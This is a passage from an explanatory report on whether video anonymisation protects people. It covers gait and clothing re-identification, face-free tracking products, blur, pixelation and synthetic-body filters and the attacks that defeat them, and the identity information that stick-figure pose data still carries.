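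Distance reduces the accuracy of face recognition more than that of gait recognition. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) tested a system called FarSight on 424 people filmed outdoors from up to 1,000 metres away or from raised positions, including drones. People changed clothes between recordings. The table shows how often the system correctly verified a person when its threshold was set to wrongly accept one in a thousand comparisons between different people.

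| Cue used | Face visible | Face hidden, too small or unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 66% | 31% |
| Gait | 66% | 61% |
| Body shape | 55% | 48% |
| All three | 83% | 65% |

FarSight's gait network identified people as well as face recognition did, even when the face was visible. But the network works from full-colour video, so its score may partly reflect build or hair as well as movement. A station camera is also much less than a kilometre from the people it films, which should help face recognition most.

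Evidence on identifying people by their companions comes mainly from vehicles and phones. In *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, Schneier (2026) writes that the American camera company Flock lets police search for vehicles that seem to be travelling together. He compares this to how the US National Security Agency found phones that were regularly near each other. The same reasoning applies to people on foot. A man in a grey jacket is easier to pick out in a station if he is pushing twins in a red pram, because few other men in grey jackets will be doing so.

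The place and time of a recording can be enough to identify someone, even if their body isn't visible. Constantin (2026) reports in *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* that another Flock tool lets police search for people by how they drive, without starting from a number plate or name. If the woman who falls needs an ambulance, the station's accident report will contain her name, the platform and the time, so anyone who can read the report can match her name to the clip, however well the operator has hidden her face.

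### How software matches two recordings

A re-identification system finds each person in the picture the same way a fall detector does. A second network then turns each figure into a vector, a list of features, often several hundred, that it has learned to compute in order to tell people apart.

During training, the network typically processes recordings in threes: two of one person and one of somebody else. If *d* is the distance between two vectors, the training adjusts the network until

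*d*(same person) + margin < *d*(different people).

After many thousands of such comparisons, recordings of the same person tend to lie close together even when the camera angle differs. To match a new recording, the system computes its vector and looks for the nearest vectors in the gallery, the set of known people. It can always treat the nearest one as a match, or only when the distance is below a threshold.

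Gait recognition does the same with a person's walk. The system in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes 30 consecutive frames, each reduced to a silhouette of only 64 by 44 pixels. The network divides what it extracts from the silhouettes into horizontal strips, from head to feet, and computes a separate set of features for each strip. The silhouettes show no face, colour or texture, but they do show the body's outline, so "gait" here includes build as well as movement.

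The network can match people who were not in its training data. Researchers train it on one group of people and test it on another. Gait3D, a dataset recorded by 39 cameras in a supermarket, has 2,000 people for training and a different 1,000 for testing. A station could therefore build a gallery from the morning's footage and search it in the afternoon without knowing anyone's name.

### How to read an identification score

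The usual score is rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the nearest gallery entry is the right person. It means little without the size of the gallery. Random guessing succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time with 40 people in the gallery and 0.1 per cent of the time with 1,000, so a rank-1 accuracy of 50 per cent is 20 times chance in the first case and 500 times chance in the second. Some tests instead use rank-20, which suits an investigator willing to look through 20 pictures, because it counts a search as successful if the right person is anywhere among the first 20 results.

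Most tests are closed-set, meaning everyone the system searches for is in the gallery. In an open-set test, some people are not in the gallery, and the system also has to return no match for them. Searching for people on public cameras is an open-set problem, since few passers-by are in any gallery.

Results differ greatly between closed-set and open-set searches. Liu and colleagues tested FarSight on galleries of nearly 900 people. With the face visible and all three cues combined, it placed the right person among the first 20 in 95.5 per cent of closed-set searches. In the open-set test, they set the threshold so that 1 per cent of searches for people outside the gallery produced a false match. At that threshold, FarSight missed 45 per cent of the people who were in the gallery.

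If a station ran this system on 10,000 passengers, one of whom was on a list of missing people, the system would produce about 100 false matches and have a 55 per cent chance of finding the missing person. False matches outnumber true ones because the target is rare, and fall alarms have the same problem because falls are rare. The problem is smaller after an incident, when the police already have a clip of one person and want to know where else that person appeared that day.

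### Current results, with and without a change of clothes

Re-identification works very well on standard tests when people wear the same clothes from one camera to the next. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5 per cent on Market-1501, a widely used collection of pedestrian images.

Results with changed clothes vary much more. In these tests, the search and gallery pictures show the same person in different outfits wherever the collection allows it, according to *MINER* (2026). *Thinking Before Matching* reports a mean average precision of 46 per cent on PRCC, a collection of 221 people with two outfits each. This measure is stricter than rank-1 because it depends on how near the top of the list all the pictures of the right person come, so the drop from 96.5 per cent looks larger than it is. The same system's mean average precision on Market-1501 was 92.5 per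 cent. It also reached 90 per cent rank-1 on VC-Clothes, but the people in that collection are characters from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, according to *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026). In *BarbieGait* (2026), one method's scores on four clothes-changing tests range from 60 to 97 per cent. A score for re-identification with changed clothes is therefore hard to interpret unless the test is named.

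Gait recognition now works well enough to matter in ordinary places. In closed-set tests, where everyone being searched for is known to be in the database, Huang and colleagues correctly matched 76 per cent of walks among the 1,000 test shoppers in Gait3D. On GREW, which comes from 882 cameras, they matched 81 per cent among 6,000 people, where a random guess would be right about once in 6,000 attempts.

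Clothes affect gait recognition too, because they change a person's outline. On SUSTech1K, a dataset that includes people with bags or umbrellas and people walking in the dark, Huang and colleagues reached 91 per cent accuracy for normal walking, 64 per cent with changed clothing and 28 per cent at night. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 65 per cent for changed clothing.

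Newer work has improved on this by adding the movement of the body's joints to the outline. *MHRGait* (2026) reports gains over an earlier silhouette method of 18 percentage points with changed clothing and 28 points at night. Adding these gains to the scores that Huang and colleagues list for the earlier method gives about 72 per cent with changed clothing and 57 per cent at night. A change of coat still offers some protection against being identified, but less than it did a year or two ago.

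Re-identification systems, like fall detectors, often do much worse in a new place. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on a university campus that may fail in a subway station. Benchmark scores therefore probably overstate how well someone could re-identify people with a ready-made model and a single leaked recording. An operator with months of its own footage has an advantage because it can train a model on the cameras it wants to search.

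### Passive and adaptive attackers

Tests of protected video also need to specify what the attacker knows. A passive attacker applies an existing identification model to the protected data without adapting it. An adaptive attacker takes recordings of people whose identities are already known, runs them through the same protection software, and trains a model on the results.

Carr and colleagues altered stick figures of 40 people. Random guessing would pick the right person 2.5 per cent of the time. A passive attacker did so for 10 per cent of the clips, and the strongest adaptive attacker for 49 per cent. Reporting only the passive attacker's result would make the protection look several times better than it is. Fewer than one in ten of the studies that Ul Amin and colleagues reviewed tested adaptive attackers.

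The adaptive attacker in this experiment has access to the protection software and already holds labelled, unprotected recordings of everyone in the gallery. A stranger who finds a leaked file would seldom have both. But a care home controls its own software and has years of contact with its residents, and a transport operator may hold recordings of its staff. The adaptive figure is therefore the relevant one for promises about what the operator itself could do.

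Even the adaptive figure covers only part of the problem. The main experiment measures closed-set identification, not how easily someone could guess a person's age or health from the same stick figures. Carr and colleagues also found that the risk was unevenly spread across individuals, so a low average doesn't mean that everyone is equally protected.

### The same red coat on two cameras

A woman in a red coat passes a camera in the ticket hall, and twenty minutes later a woman in a red coat appears on another camera. Noting the red coat each time only describes clothing, but if a guard or the software concludes that they are the same woman, that is re-identification, whether or not it is correct.

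How likely the match is to be correct depends on how many people she could be confused with. Suppose 20,000 people pass through the station that afternoon and one in 500 wears a red coat. That makes about 40 red coats, so the coat alone is poor evidence. Now suppose the second camera is two minutes' walk from the first and only 100 people pass it when she could arrive. On average, 0.2 of them would be strangers in red coats, so the match is probably right, mostly because the time and place rule out nearly everyone else in a red coat.

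Nobody has identified the woman at this point, but the operator has a record of where she went. The record may include someone else's movements if the match was wrong. If she wore a different coat the next day, the system would not link her to the record unless it had also used her build or walk.

### The only wheelchair user in the lounge

Suppose a care home has 20 residents, only one of whom uses a wheelchair, and a camera in the lounge records only silhouettes. One frame is enough to single her out, and any member of staff can name her. Neither step requires the recognition software described above, so its rank-1 accuracy doesn't measure this risk.

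A technician at the software company in another city sees an unknown person in a wheelchair in the same frame. The technician has singled her out and learned something about her health, but has not identified her. So the same data can identify her to one person and not to another. If the home sends the company a list of residents and their needs, the technician could identify her too.

If only one resident of a care home uses a wheelchair, staff will recognise her by it even if the video is blurred more heavily. Removing the picture altogether might not help either, because everyone who works there could identify her from a text alert reading "fall from wheelchair, lounge, 15.10". If three more wheelchair users moved in, the alert would no longer single her out, but it would still reveal that whoever fell uses a wheelchair. Staff need to know who has fallen, so the alert is partly meant to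 identify her to them. The risk is that other people who receive the alert or the stored clip could identify her too.

### Tools that follow people without using faces

Several companies sell software that finds people by clothing and build. The best documented is Track, from the American company Veritone. Users search by body size, gender, hair style, clothes, shoes or accessories, and the software can assemble a timeline of one person's appearances across locations and video feeds. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities. It worked only on recorded video at the time, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said a live version was less than a year away.

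According to Queen Mary University of London, Veritone's tracking software uses technology from VSL, a spin-off that Veritone bought in 2022. VSL's founder, Professor Gong, had spent decades developing ways to track people and vehicles in public spaces.

With Flock's version, officers type a description and the software looks for people who fit it. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police have used it at least hundreds of times to look for people rather than cars, with searches such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned race, and some covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Officers can also receive alerts about new matches and, with permission, search the cameras of businesses and neighbouring properties, according to Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse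 engineered* reports that the search for people needs a full video camera and doesn't work on a number-plate reader. Cisco, which sells cameras to businesses, offers a tool that follows a person across a customer's own cameras by "full-body characteristics", according to its *Cross-Camera Tracking*.

All three companies stress that these tools do not use facial recognition. Cisco calls its search "privacy-first", and Veritone advertises tracking "without using biometric data". These claims describe which cues the software uses, not what a customer can find out with it. A timeline of one person's appearances is re-identification whichever cues produced it. Wessler considers following someone in this way across many saved videos "pretty equivalent to face recognition".

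Flock's search is a less clear case. It looks for attributes in a typed description and may return many different people, so the search alone re-identifies nobody. It becomes re-identification when an officer decides that two of the clips show the same man. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* reports that Flock denies its people search can "track people or vehicles over time". But an officer who keeps an alert running for an unusual outfit could do much of that tracking by hand.

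Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, describes Track as a "culling tool" that helps investigators find the important parts of long recordings. This is useful because nobody can watch thousands of hours of video. Steelberg said the original idea was to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". The software can do both. Once police have a timeline, they may need only one more record to get a name, such as a card payment at a ticket machine or the address the person went home to.

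## Blurring, pixelation and silhouettes

Blurring the face is still the usual way to protect people in published video, although it does little against software that tracks them by clothing and build. An operator can also alter or cover the whole body in the image, or replace it with a generated one. These methods differ in how much information they leave for an attacker and for a fall detector.

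### How each filter changes the picture

A black-and-white digital picture is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Gaussian blur replaces each number with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, giving nearer pixels more weight. With weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, a pixel of 60 between neighbours of 200 and 40 becomes 90. This softens edges but leaves as many numbers as before, so someone who knows the weights can write one equation per pixel and solve for the original picture, apart from rounding errors. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Privacy Blur* that blurring spreads information out without removing it.

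Pixelation divides the picture into blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average value. For example, a patch of 16 pixels where a pale sleeve meets a dark coat could be divided into four blocks, with each pixel's brightness measured from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Block | Original pixels | After pixelation |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 200, 180, 190, 190 | 190 |
| Top right | 60, 40, 50, 50 | 50 |
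| Bottom left | 90, 110, 100, 100 | 100 |
| Bottom right | 30, 20, 25, 25 | 25 |

Pixelation has replaced sixteen numbers with four averages. Nobody can calculate the sleeve's texture from these, because the average of 190, for example, could also have come from pixels of 255, 125, 255 and 125. But the patch is still bright at the top left and dark on the right, and if few other passengers' clothes produce that pattern, it helps to identify this passenger.

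Lowering the resolution leaves the same information as pixelation, because it keeps one pixel per block instead of several identical ones. A low-resolution sensor protects privacy more, because it never records the detail.

A solid mask gives every covered pixel the same value. A rectangular mask also hides the body's outline, while a mask that follows the outline produces a silhouette, which still shows posture and movement.

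Synthetic replacement swaps a person's face or body for a computer-generated one. *ReGenHuman* (Sun, Barkataki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that greys out the person and draws a stick figure over the grey area. A video generator then adds a new person in the same posture, guided by a written description of the scene. The generator receives none of the original person's pixels.

### Hiding the face or the whole body

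In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) blurred the faces in five collections of pedestrian pictures and tested six re-identification models on them. Average rank-1 accuracy fell from 66.7 to 65.5 per cent, then recovered to 66.3 per cent when the team retrained the models on the blurred pictures. On Market-1501, blacking out the face lowered the best model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Faces in such pictures are often tiny or turned away, so the models relied little on them even before blurring.

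Hiding the face makes it harder to match someone with a passport photograph, but it leaves other cues to identity. *StablePrivacy* (2026) lists clothing, body shape, accessories, hair and skin tone, and gait also remains visible. Blurring or pixelating the whole body weakens these cues but keeps the main colours and the rough build. A silhouette removes the colours but keeps the build and gait. A rectangle that moves with the person leaves little more than height, path and walking speed. It may still reveal a fall, because it changes from tall to wide, but it would reveal very little about a punch. None of these filters changes where or when the person was filmed, or who was with them.

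Sun and colleagues measured how well whole-body filters hide identity. They altered 500 recordings of people walking, then used an existing re-identification model to search for each person in an unaltered gallery. The table gives rank-1 accuracy.

| Filter | Same clothes | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Face blurred | 100% | 87% |
| Whole body pixelated | 100% | 85% |
| Whole body blurred | 50% | 40% |
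| Whole body blacked out | 8% | 17% |
| Body replaced by their system | 3% | 1% |

Pixelating the whole body did almost nothing to hide identity here, probably because the blocks were small compared with the person. Mahloujifar and colleagues found pixelation much safer than blur, but they covered the whole hidden region with a grid of at most four by four blocks. A promise to pixelate people therefore means little unless the operator also says how many blocks cover each person.

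### What the filters cost in accuracy

*Through the PRISM* (Nizielski, 2026), a Leiden bachelor's thesis, tested blur, pixelation and solid masks at three strengths on the head, arms, legs, whole body or background, in 45 combinations. A model trained on unaltered video labelled short clips of 51 kinds of action, such as climbing and hitting. It got 86.7 per cent right on unaltered clips, 85.5 per cent with the head pixelated at medium strength, and 81.8 per cent with the whole body pixelated at that strength. Blacking out the whole body reduced accuracy to 70.7 per cent. Blacking out the background instead reduced it to 68.0 per cent, so the model must have been using the surroundings to recognise actions. The surroundings should matter less for falls, which can happen anywhere.

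Nizielski judged medium-strength head pixelation the best balance between accuracy and privacy. The privacy test used three networks to classify whether a clip revealed attributes such as gender or skin colour, and did not test whether anyone could be recognised. The summary score was the highest accuracy any network reached on any attribute. It fell from 88.6 to 81.7 per cent with the head pixelated and to 82.9 per cent with the whole body pixelated. Average precision across all five attributes gave the opposite ranking, falling from 77 to 72 per cent for the head and to 63 per cent for the whole body. The thesis is good evidence that pixelating heads reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't show that this protects people from re-identification, and the earlier results with hidden faces suggest that it would not.

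Software can recognise actions from stick figures only if it can still find the person's joints in the altered picture. Raza, Lochhead and Fisher tested this at Edinburgh on 27 videos of people eating, in *Effect of Face Obfuscation Methods on Pose-Based Action Recognition*. The system labelled 70.3 per cent of actions correctly with faces visible, 72.1 and 66.4 per cent with two kinds of synthetic face, and 59.1 per cent with blurred faces. The team concluded that action recognition was essentially unaffected, which is fair for synthetic faces but not for blur. Each round of testing used only nine videos, so differences of a few points mean little.

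Eating is also an unusually hard case, because the hand keeps moving to the face. Falls and kicks depend more on the hips and legs, so blurring the face should do less harm. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a model to locate body surfaces in pictures with hidden faces, and its score fell only from 65.2 to between 62.8 and 63.4, depending on the filter.

Filters can also remove something staff need to see after an alarm. Climent-Pérez and Florez-Revuelta, in *Protection of visual privacy in videos acquired with RGB cameras*, give the example of choking, where a health worker may need to check the colour of the person's face.

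### Training software to recognise blurred people

An adaptive attacker can recognise the person in a blurred picture without restoring it, by training a recogniser on pictures blurred in the same way. In 2016, Hill and colleagues and McPherson and colleagues showed that software trained this way could read pixelated letters and digits. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider those demonstrations limited because they used simple pictures, small pixel blocks and only a handful of possible answers.

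Zhang, Ye and Yang (2022), in *Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images*, ran the same kind of attack on images of whole pedestrians. On Market-1501, an ordinary re-identification model had a rank-1 accuracy of 95.7 per cent on clear pictures and 20.6 per cent on blurred ones. Training on blurred pictures raised the latter to 67.3 per cent, and training on pixelated pictures raised accuracy on those from 20.2 to 64.3 per cent. The attack was much less successful on MSMT17, a larger collection from 15 cameras, where training raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 3.9 to 15.2 per cent. In both collections, though, testing only the ordinary model would have understated the risk from blurred pictures by a factor of three or four.

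People can recognise blurred pedestrians too. Zhang and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of blurred pictures and asked whether both showed the same person. The volunteers were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Nizielski's thesis shows how much retraining matters for attributes as well. To compare simple filters with two networks that learn what to hide, Nizielski trained the attacker on altered video. On the larger of two test sets, full-body pixelation leaked about as much as the learned methods, with the attacker's average precision at 73 per cent against 72 and 70. Precision was only 77 per cent on unaltered clips, so pixelation lowered it by about four points, compared with 14 in the main experiment, where the attacker was trained only on clear pictures. The two experiments used different models and labels, so retraining alone doesn't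 explain the gap. The comparison with the learned methods is also weak on accuracy, because Nizielski's action recogniser reached only 33 per cent on unaltered clips, while the learned methods reached about 50 per cent on protected ones. The measure is a further problem, because Ul Amin and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the studies they reviewed report this kind of average precision, with inconsistent definitions.

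### Restoring the original picture

Attackers can also try to undo the filter. Mahloujifar and colleagues adjust random noise until its blurred version matches the blurred picture they want to restore. To avoid exposing real people, they tested this on digits and number plates. Software read 35 per cent of the characters on blurred plates before restoration and 88 per cent afterwards. With a stronger blur, the figure rose from 26 to 60 per cent. On plates pixelated to four by four blocks, it stayed at 24.6 per cent, close to the 22 per cent the software scored when the whole plate was one flat colour.

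Dietlmeier and colleagues argued that a strong blur permanently destroys detail, and that sharpening software only invents a plausible face. The number-plate results support this for coarse pixelation but not for blur. Dietlmeier and colleagues blurred faces with a radius of an eighth of the face's width. Mahloujifar and colleagues blurred handwritten digits slightly more strongly, relative to their width, yet restoration raised the share of digits that software could read from 48 to 80 per cent. But the attacker in that test knew the exact blurring program and its settings, and a station's compressed video would probably be harder to restore.

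In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) tested whether hidden faces can be restored. They trained a network on pairs of clear and altered portraits of 4,500 people, used it to restore altered portraits of 300 others, and ran face recognition software on the results. Of 15 methods for hiding faces, 11 were at least partly reversible, including blur, pixelation and a black bar over the eyes. The attacker didn't need to know how the filter worked, but had to be able to run other pictures through it. Training on a different filter or strength gave worse results, so secret settings offer some protection against outsiders, though none against the operator's own staff. The portraits were sharp and close up, whereas a roof camera records far less of a face, which gives the network less to restore.

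### How well masks and synthetic bodies resist attack

Defenders of solid masks and synthetic replacement argue that these methods leave little information for such attacks to use. For faces, the evidence mostly supports them. A box over the whole face removes everything inside it. When Todt and colleagues tried to restore portraits with synthetic faces, they never identified more than 15 per cent of them. That is still well above the 0.3 per cent expected from guessing among 300 people, and recognisers trained directly on the synthetic faces did better than the restoration network.

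Whole bodies are harder to protect. The gait recognition system described earlier matched most shoppers' walks from silhouettes alone. Climent-Pérez and Florez-Revuelta present silhouettes as safer than blur or pixelation, which makes sense when the viewer is human. Blacked-out bodies got low scores in Sun and colleagues' test, but the model was trained on ordinary video, so those scores are little guide to how well an operator could recognize people with a gait model trained on its own silhouettes.

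The same caution applies to replacing people with generated bodies. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reported that a slight change of colour was enough to defeat a re-identification model. Sun and colleagues tested that system with a newer model, which found the right person in 96 per cent of searches when clothes were unchanged.

In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) tested their system for replacing people with generated ones against several recognition models. They took 50 clips and tried to match the original person from an early part of each clip with the generated person from a later part. Before replacement, the right match came first 95 per cent of the time. Afterwards, face recognition succeeded in 5 per cent of searches, models that use general appearance in about 25 per cent, and gait recognition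 in 43 per cent. Guessing would succeed about 2 per cent of the time. The system draws the new person inside the original's outline, which preserves much of the original's build and walk.

The gait figure may be somewhat too high, because both parts of a clip show the same activity from a similar angle. But the attackers had trained only on ordinary video, and one trained on generated bodies might do better. The system gives a person a different new appearance in each clip, which prevents linking clips by appearance. It could in principle change the person's walk too, but that would alter the movement that a fall detector needs.

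### When the filter misses someone

All of these filters depend on software finding the person first, except lowering the resolution of the whole picture. Climent-Pérez and Florez-Revuelta, who design filters for cameras in older people's homes, warn that a few missed frames can reveal who someone is. At 25 frames a second, software that finds a person in 99 per cent of frames leaves 15 frames a minute unfiltered. The face detector that Dietlmeier and colleagues used missed about 100 faces in 1,003 pictures from an airport.

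A fall makes such a failure more likely. Older depth cameras, built for video games, often lost track of people lying on the floor, and the software in the French trial confused people on the ground with objects. The same mistake can therefore prevent an alarm and leave the person who fell unmasked.

Climent-Pérez and Florez-Revuelta reduce the risk by combining the masks from two networks and enlarging them. Their system also shows a stored picture of the empty room and draws the filtered person on top, so a sleeve that sticks out of the mask doesn't appear. But the system has to update the stored picture when furniture moves, and anyone both networks miss can then become part of the background. The method suits a bedroom better than a station platform, which is rarely empty long enough for a camera to record the background.

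## Stick figures: what they keep of behaviour and of identity

A stick figure removes more of a person's appearance than any of these filters, because it replaces the picture with a list of joint positions. The list contains no face, clothes, skin or silhouette. The positions may still help identify someone, although developers often call such data anonymous. They have to describe movement well enough for software to recognise a fall or a kick, and people differ in how they move and in how long their limbs are.

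### How software finds the joints

A pose estimation network produces a separate map of a picture for each kind of joint. The map for left knees has a value for every position in the picture, which is high where the network finds something resembling a left knee. The position with the highest value is used as the joint's position, and the value itself serves as a confidence score. Developers train the network on pictures with hand-marked joints.

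When several people are in view, the software also has to match each joint to the right person. Some programs cut out each person first and look for one set of joints in each cut-out. OpenPose, a widely used program, finds all the joints in the picture at once and predicts which way each limb runs, so that it can connect an elbow to the wrist of the same arm. Both methods have trouble when people overlap. A cut-out may contain two people's arms, and OpenPose may connect one person's elbow to a neighbour's wrist.

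An ordinary camera gives each joint's position in two dimensions. A common format has 17 joints, or 34 numbers per frame. A depth camera such as Microsoft's Kinect v2 also measures distance, so it gives 25 joints in three dimensions, or 75 numbers per frame.

### How software classifies the movement

Many classifiers treat the recording as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points are the joints. Lines connect joints that share a bone, such as the knee and the ankle, and also connect each joint to itself in the frames before and after. Each layer of the network recalculates the numbers for a joint from that joint and its neighbours. In simplified form, for a knee in frame *t*:

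new knee(*t*) = *a* × knee(*t*) + *b* × hip(*t*) + *c* × ankle(*t*) + *d* × knee(*t* − 1) + *e* × knee(*t* + 1)

The network learns the weights *a* to *e* during training. After one layer, the knee's numbers also reflect the hip and the ankle. After several layers, they reflect the whole body over a longer stretch of time. A final step turns the numbers for all the joints into a score for each action.

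A transformer computes, for each pair of points, how much weight to give one when updating the other, instead of using fixed lines between them. It can therefore relate a hand directly to a foot, or the frame in which a woman trips to the frame in which she lands.

Golda and colleagues used a graph network with two branches, one for ordinary behaviour and one for abnormal behaviour. To the ordinary branch they added a memory unit that stores typical patterns of normal movement and uses them to approximate each new movement. The memory unit raised the AUC from 0.93 to 0.96 on the public videos of fallen people, but left it at 0.72 on the team's own recordings of fights and aggression. Two earlier methods that also used only stick figures scored 0.60 and 0.59 on those recordings; guessing would score 0.50.

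These results are from 2022, and newer classifiers may do better. The team did not test a detector on the raw video of the same scenes, so the scores don't show how much accuracy is lost by using stick figures instead.

### Stick figures and silhouettes in a dementia unit

*Privacy-Protecting Behaviours of Risk Detection in People with Dementia using Videos* (Mishra, 2022) compared stick figures with raw video, using recordings from a hallway in the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute's dementia unit. The model trained on about 21 hours of ordinary activity. The test covered about nine hours, in which one resident was agitated or aggressive for 22.55 minutes. Other residents, staff and visitors also appeared in the recordings.

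The model was an anomaly detector that learned to rebuild five-second clips of normal activity. It received the stick figures or silhouettes as pictures, not as joint coordinates. Software drew them either in the original room or on an empty background and shrank each frame to 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives the AUC for the version of the model that rebuilt each frame separately.

| What the model received | Room visible | Room removed |
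|---|---|---|
| Raw video | 0.82 | not tested |
| Stick figures from OpenPose | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Stick figures from Detectron2, another program | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Silhouettes | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Stick figures and silhouettes did about as well as raw video when the room was visible. When the room was removed, performance dropped much more for silhouettes than for stick figures, probably because a silhouette hides an arm in front of the body, while a stick figure still shows it.

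These results come from one resident and one camera, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 is not meaningful. The model also raised many false alarms, and large moving objects and crowds in the hallway seem to have caused many of them. Mishra measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall and so accounts for how rare the incidents are. Guessing would score 0.05. Raw video scored 0.13, and the stick figures scored between 0.12 and 0.14. OpenPose figures without the room scored marginally highest, so the advantage of keeping the room is less certain than the AUC suggests.

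The study therefore supports replacing people with stick figures in a care home, at least for this kind of detector, since the raw video gave no better results. Nobody tried to identify the people in the altered pictures, so the study provides no evidence about anonymity. In UHN Research's *Better Care while Protecting Privacy*, an announcement from the institute's hospital network, Mishra nevertheless said that by reducing video to positional body data, "privacy can be guaranteed". Pictures that keep the room also keep the wheelchairs and walking frames, which staff may recognise.

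### Objects, contact and hidden limbs

The risky behaviour that care homes want to detect includes banging on doors and throwing furniture. Joint coordinates don't include the door or the furniture, and Mishra thinks this is why detection got worse when the input left out the room.

The same problem affects Müller's plan to detect firearms. A stick figure doesn't show a rifle, so his system would have to recognise the way a person holds one. He told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that people who use a gun hold it at the hip or against the shoulder, and that software can detect this. But someone filming with a camera on their shoulder may hold their arms in much the same way, and the coordinates would not show the difference.

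Contact is also hard to interpret, as with the hug and the stranglehold, and the classifier's design can make this worse. If it analyses each person as a separate graph, no line connects the attacker's fist to the victim's head, so it has to recognise a punch from the attacker's arm alone. Someone swinging a bag onto their shoulder may look similar.

Furniture and other people hide limbs from the camera. Mastroberardino's Milan master's thesis, *A Multi-View Skeleton-Based Pipeline for Body Behaviour Recognition in Inclusive Care Settings*, describes this problem at a daycare centre for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, where two fixed cameras filmed everyday activities. The cameras provided 17,372 and 11,580 usable two-second samples of individual people, but only 607 samples were left for three-dimensional stick figures, which needed reliable data from both cameras.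 A fight detector needs moments when both members of a pair are visible and reliably tracked, and these were so rare that the thesis treats its analysis of interactions as exploratory.

The software had to choose between standing, sitting, a closed posture, and a combined category for repetitive movement and withdrawal from the group. With one camera it labelled 69 or 73 per cent of samples correctly, but mostly because one posture was very common. Averaged over the four categories, it found only 30 or 35 per cent of the examples, where guessing would find 25 per cent. Falls involve larger movements and should be easier to detect, but someone who falls behind a table leaves the same gaps in the data.

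### The claim that a stick figure is anonymous

Müller told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin in June 2026 that his system immediately converts people into stick figures and analyses only those. He said that a stick figure has no identity, sex, skin colour, origin or religion, and is therefore completely anonymous.

He is right about skin colour in that the classifier can't use it, because joint coordinates contain no colour. But the pose estimation network works on the original picture. If it places joints less accurately on some people than on others, those errors reach the classifier through the stick figures. Marx warned that a data set collected in his own university's computer science department would probably contain too many white people and too many men. Nobody at the hearing had error rates for different groups.

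Coordinates don't record origin or religion either, but the camera's location can suggest them. Müller said that a system able to recognise a raised gun could have saved two lives if it had been installed outside the synagogue in Halle, which a gunman attacked in 2019. If such a system stored its stick figures, a figure that entered the synagogue every Saturday morning would suggest the person's religion about as clearly as a photograph would.

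The claim about sex is wrong in general. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, trained networks to classify people as male or female from three-dimensional joint positions. The data came from 100 people performing everyday activities, half in their twenties and half aged 64 to 88. The networks were right 87 per cent of the time on people who had not appeared in the training data, where guessing would be right half the time. Müller's software doesn't try to classify sex, but someone else with the same coordinates could.

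Niklas Schrader of the Left party asked Marx whether the conversion makes people anonymous. He wondered about people whose disability affects how they move, especially if the police can combine the stick figures with other data. Marx replied that the conversion clearly does not make people anonymous, and described two ways to identify the person behind a stick figure, one using timestamps and the other using gait.

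### Matching by time and place

The timestamp method needs no recognition software. Suppose the system stores a stick figure of the woman who trips over the bag, labelled with the camera number and the time, 8.14. Anyone who also has that camera's video can go to 8.14 and see her. If five people were on the platform, the position of the joints in the picture shows which one she was. This works however little the coordinates reveal about her body.

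Mastroberardino did something very similar for a harmless purpose. The thesis describes its stick figures as anonymous and free of identity-related information. But the labels for people's behaviour came from watching the video, so someone had to match each person in the video to a stick figure by hand, using time, position and visual inspection. The matching was good enough to distinguish the centre's educators from its participants.

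The method works only for someone who has both recordings. Berlin's police expect to store video for a month, so the stick figures could not be anonymous to them during that time. A research institute that receives the coordinates without times, camera numbers or video can't use the method and would have to identify people from their movement.

### How much identity the joints contain

Marx's other method relies on gait recognition, which works on ordinary video. He said that a stick figure represents gait well, and that a long-time employee of Fraunhofer, the organisation behind Müller's software, had described the risk in a doctoral dissertation.

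The best measurements come from Carr and colleagues, who developed MIRAGE. Before altering any stick figures, they trained a graph network to recognise the 40 people in their test from raw joint data. It identified the person correctly in 75.4 per cent of clips, 30 times the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing. Moon and colleagues had earlier reached about 80 per cent on the same data set, and in 97 per cent of cases the right person was among the five most likely. The clips show everyday actions such as clapping and kicking, so the networks could identify people without footage of them walking.

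Stick figures keep two kinds of information that can identify a person. Limb lengths and body proportions stay the same whatever the person is doing. Posture, timing and arm swing vary more, but they also differ between people.

The training and test clips came from different cameras filming the same laboratory sessions, so the results don't show whether the network would recognise someone a month later. Carr and colleagues also tested software on the harder task of judging whether two clips show the same stranger, which someone would need to do to follow an unknown passenger from one camera to another. The software was right for 67 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

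Müller's claim that a stick figure has no identity is true only in the sense that his classifier isn't given names. The coordinates still contain information about identity.

### Altering the joints to hide identity

If raw stick figures reveal identity, software can move the joints before anyone else receives them. Moon and colleagues trained one network to do this against two others. One of these recognises the action and stays fixed. The other tries to recognise the person and keeps learning. For each frame, the altering network computes a small correction and adds it to the joint positions. It learns to make the following total as small as possible:

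error in recognising the action − α × uncertainty about the person + β × (distance the joints move)²

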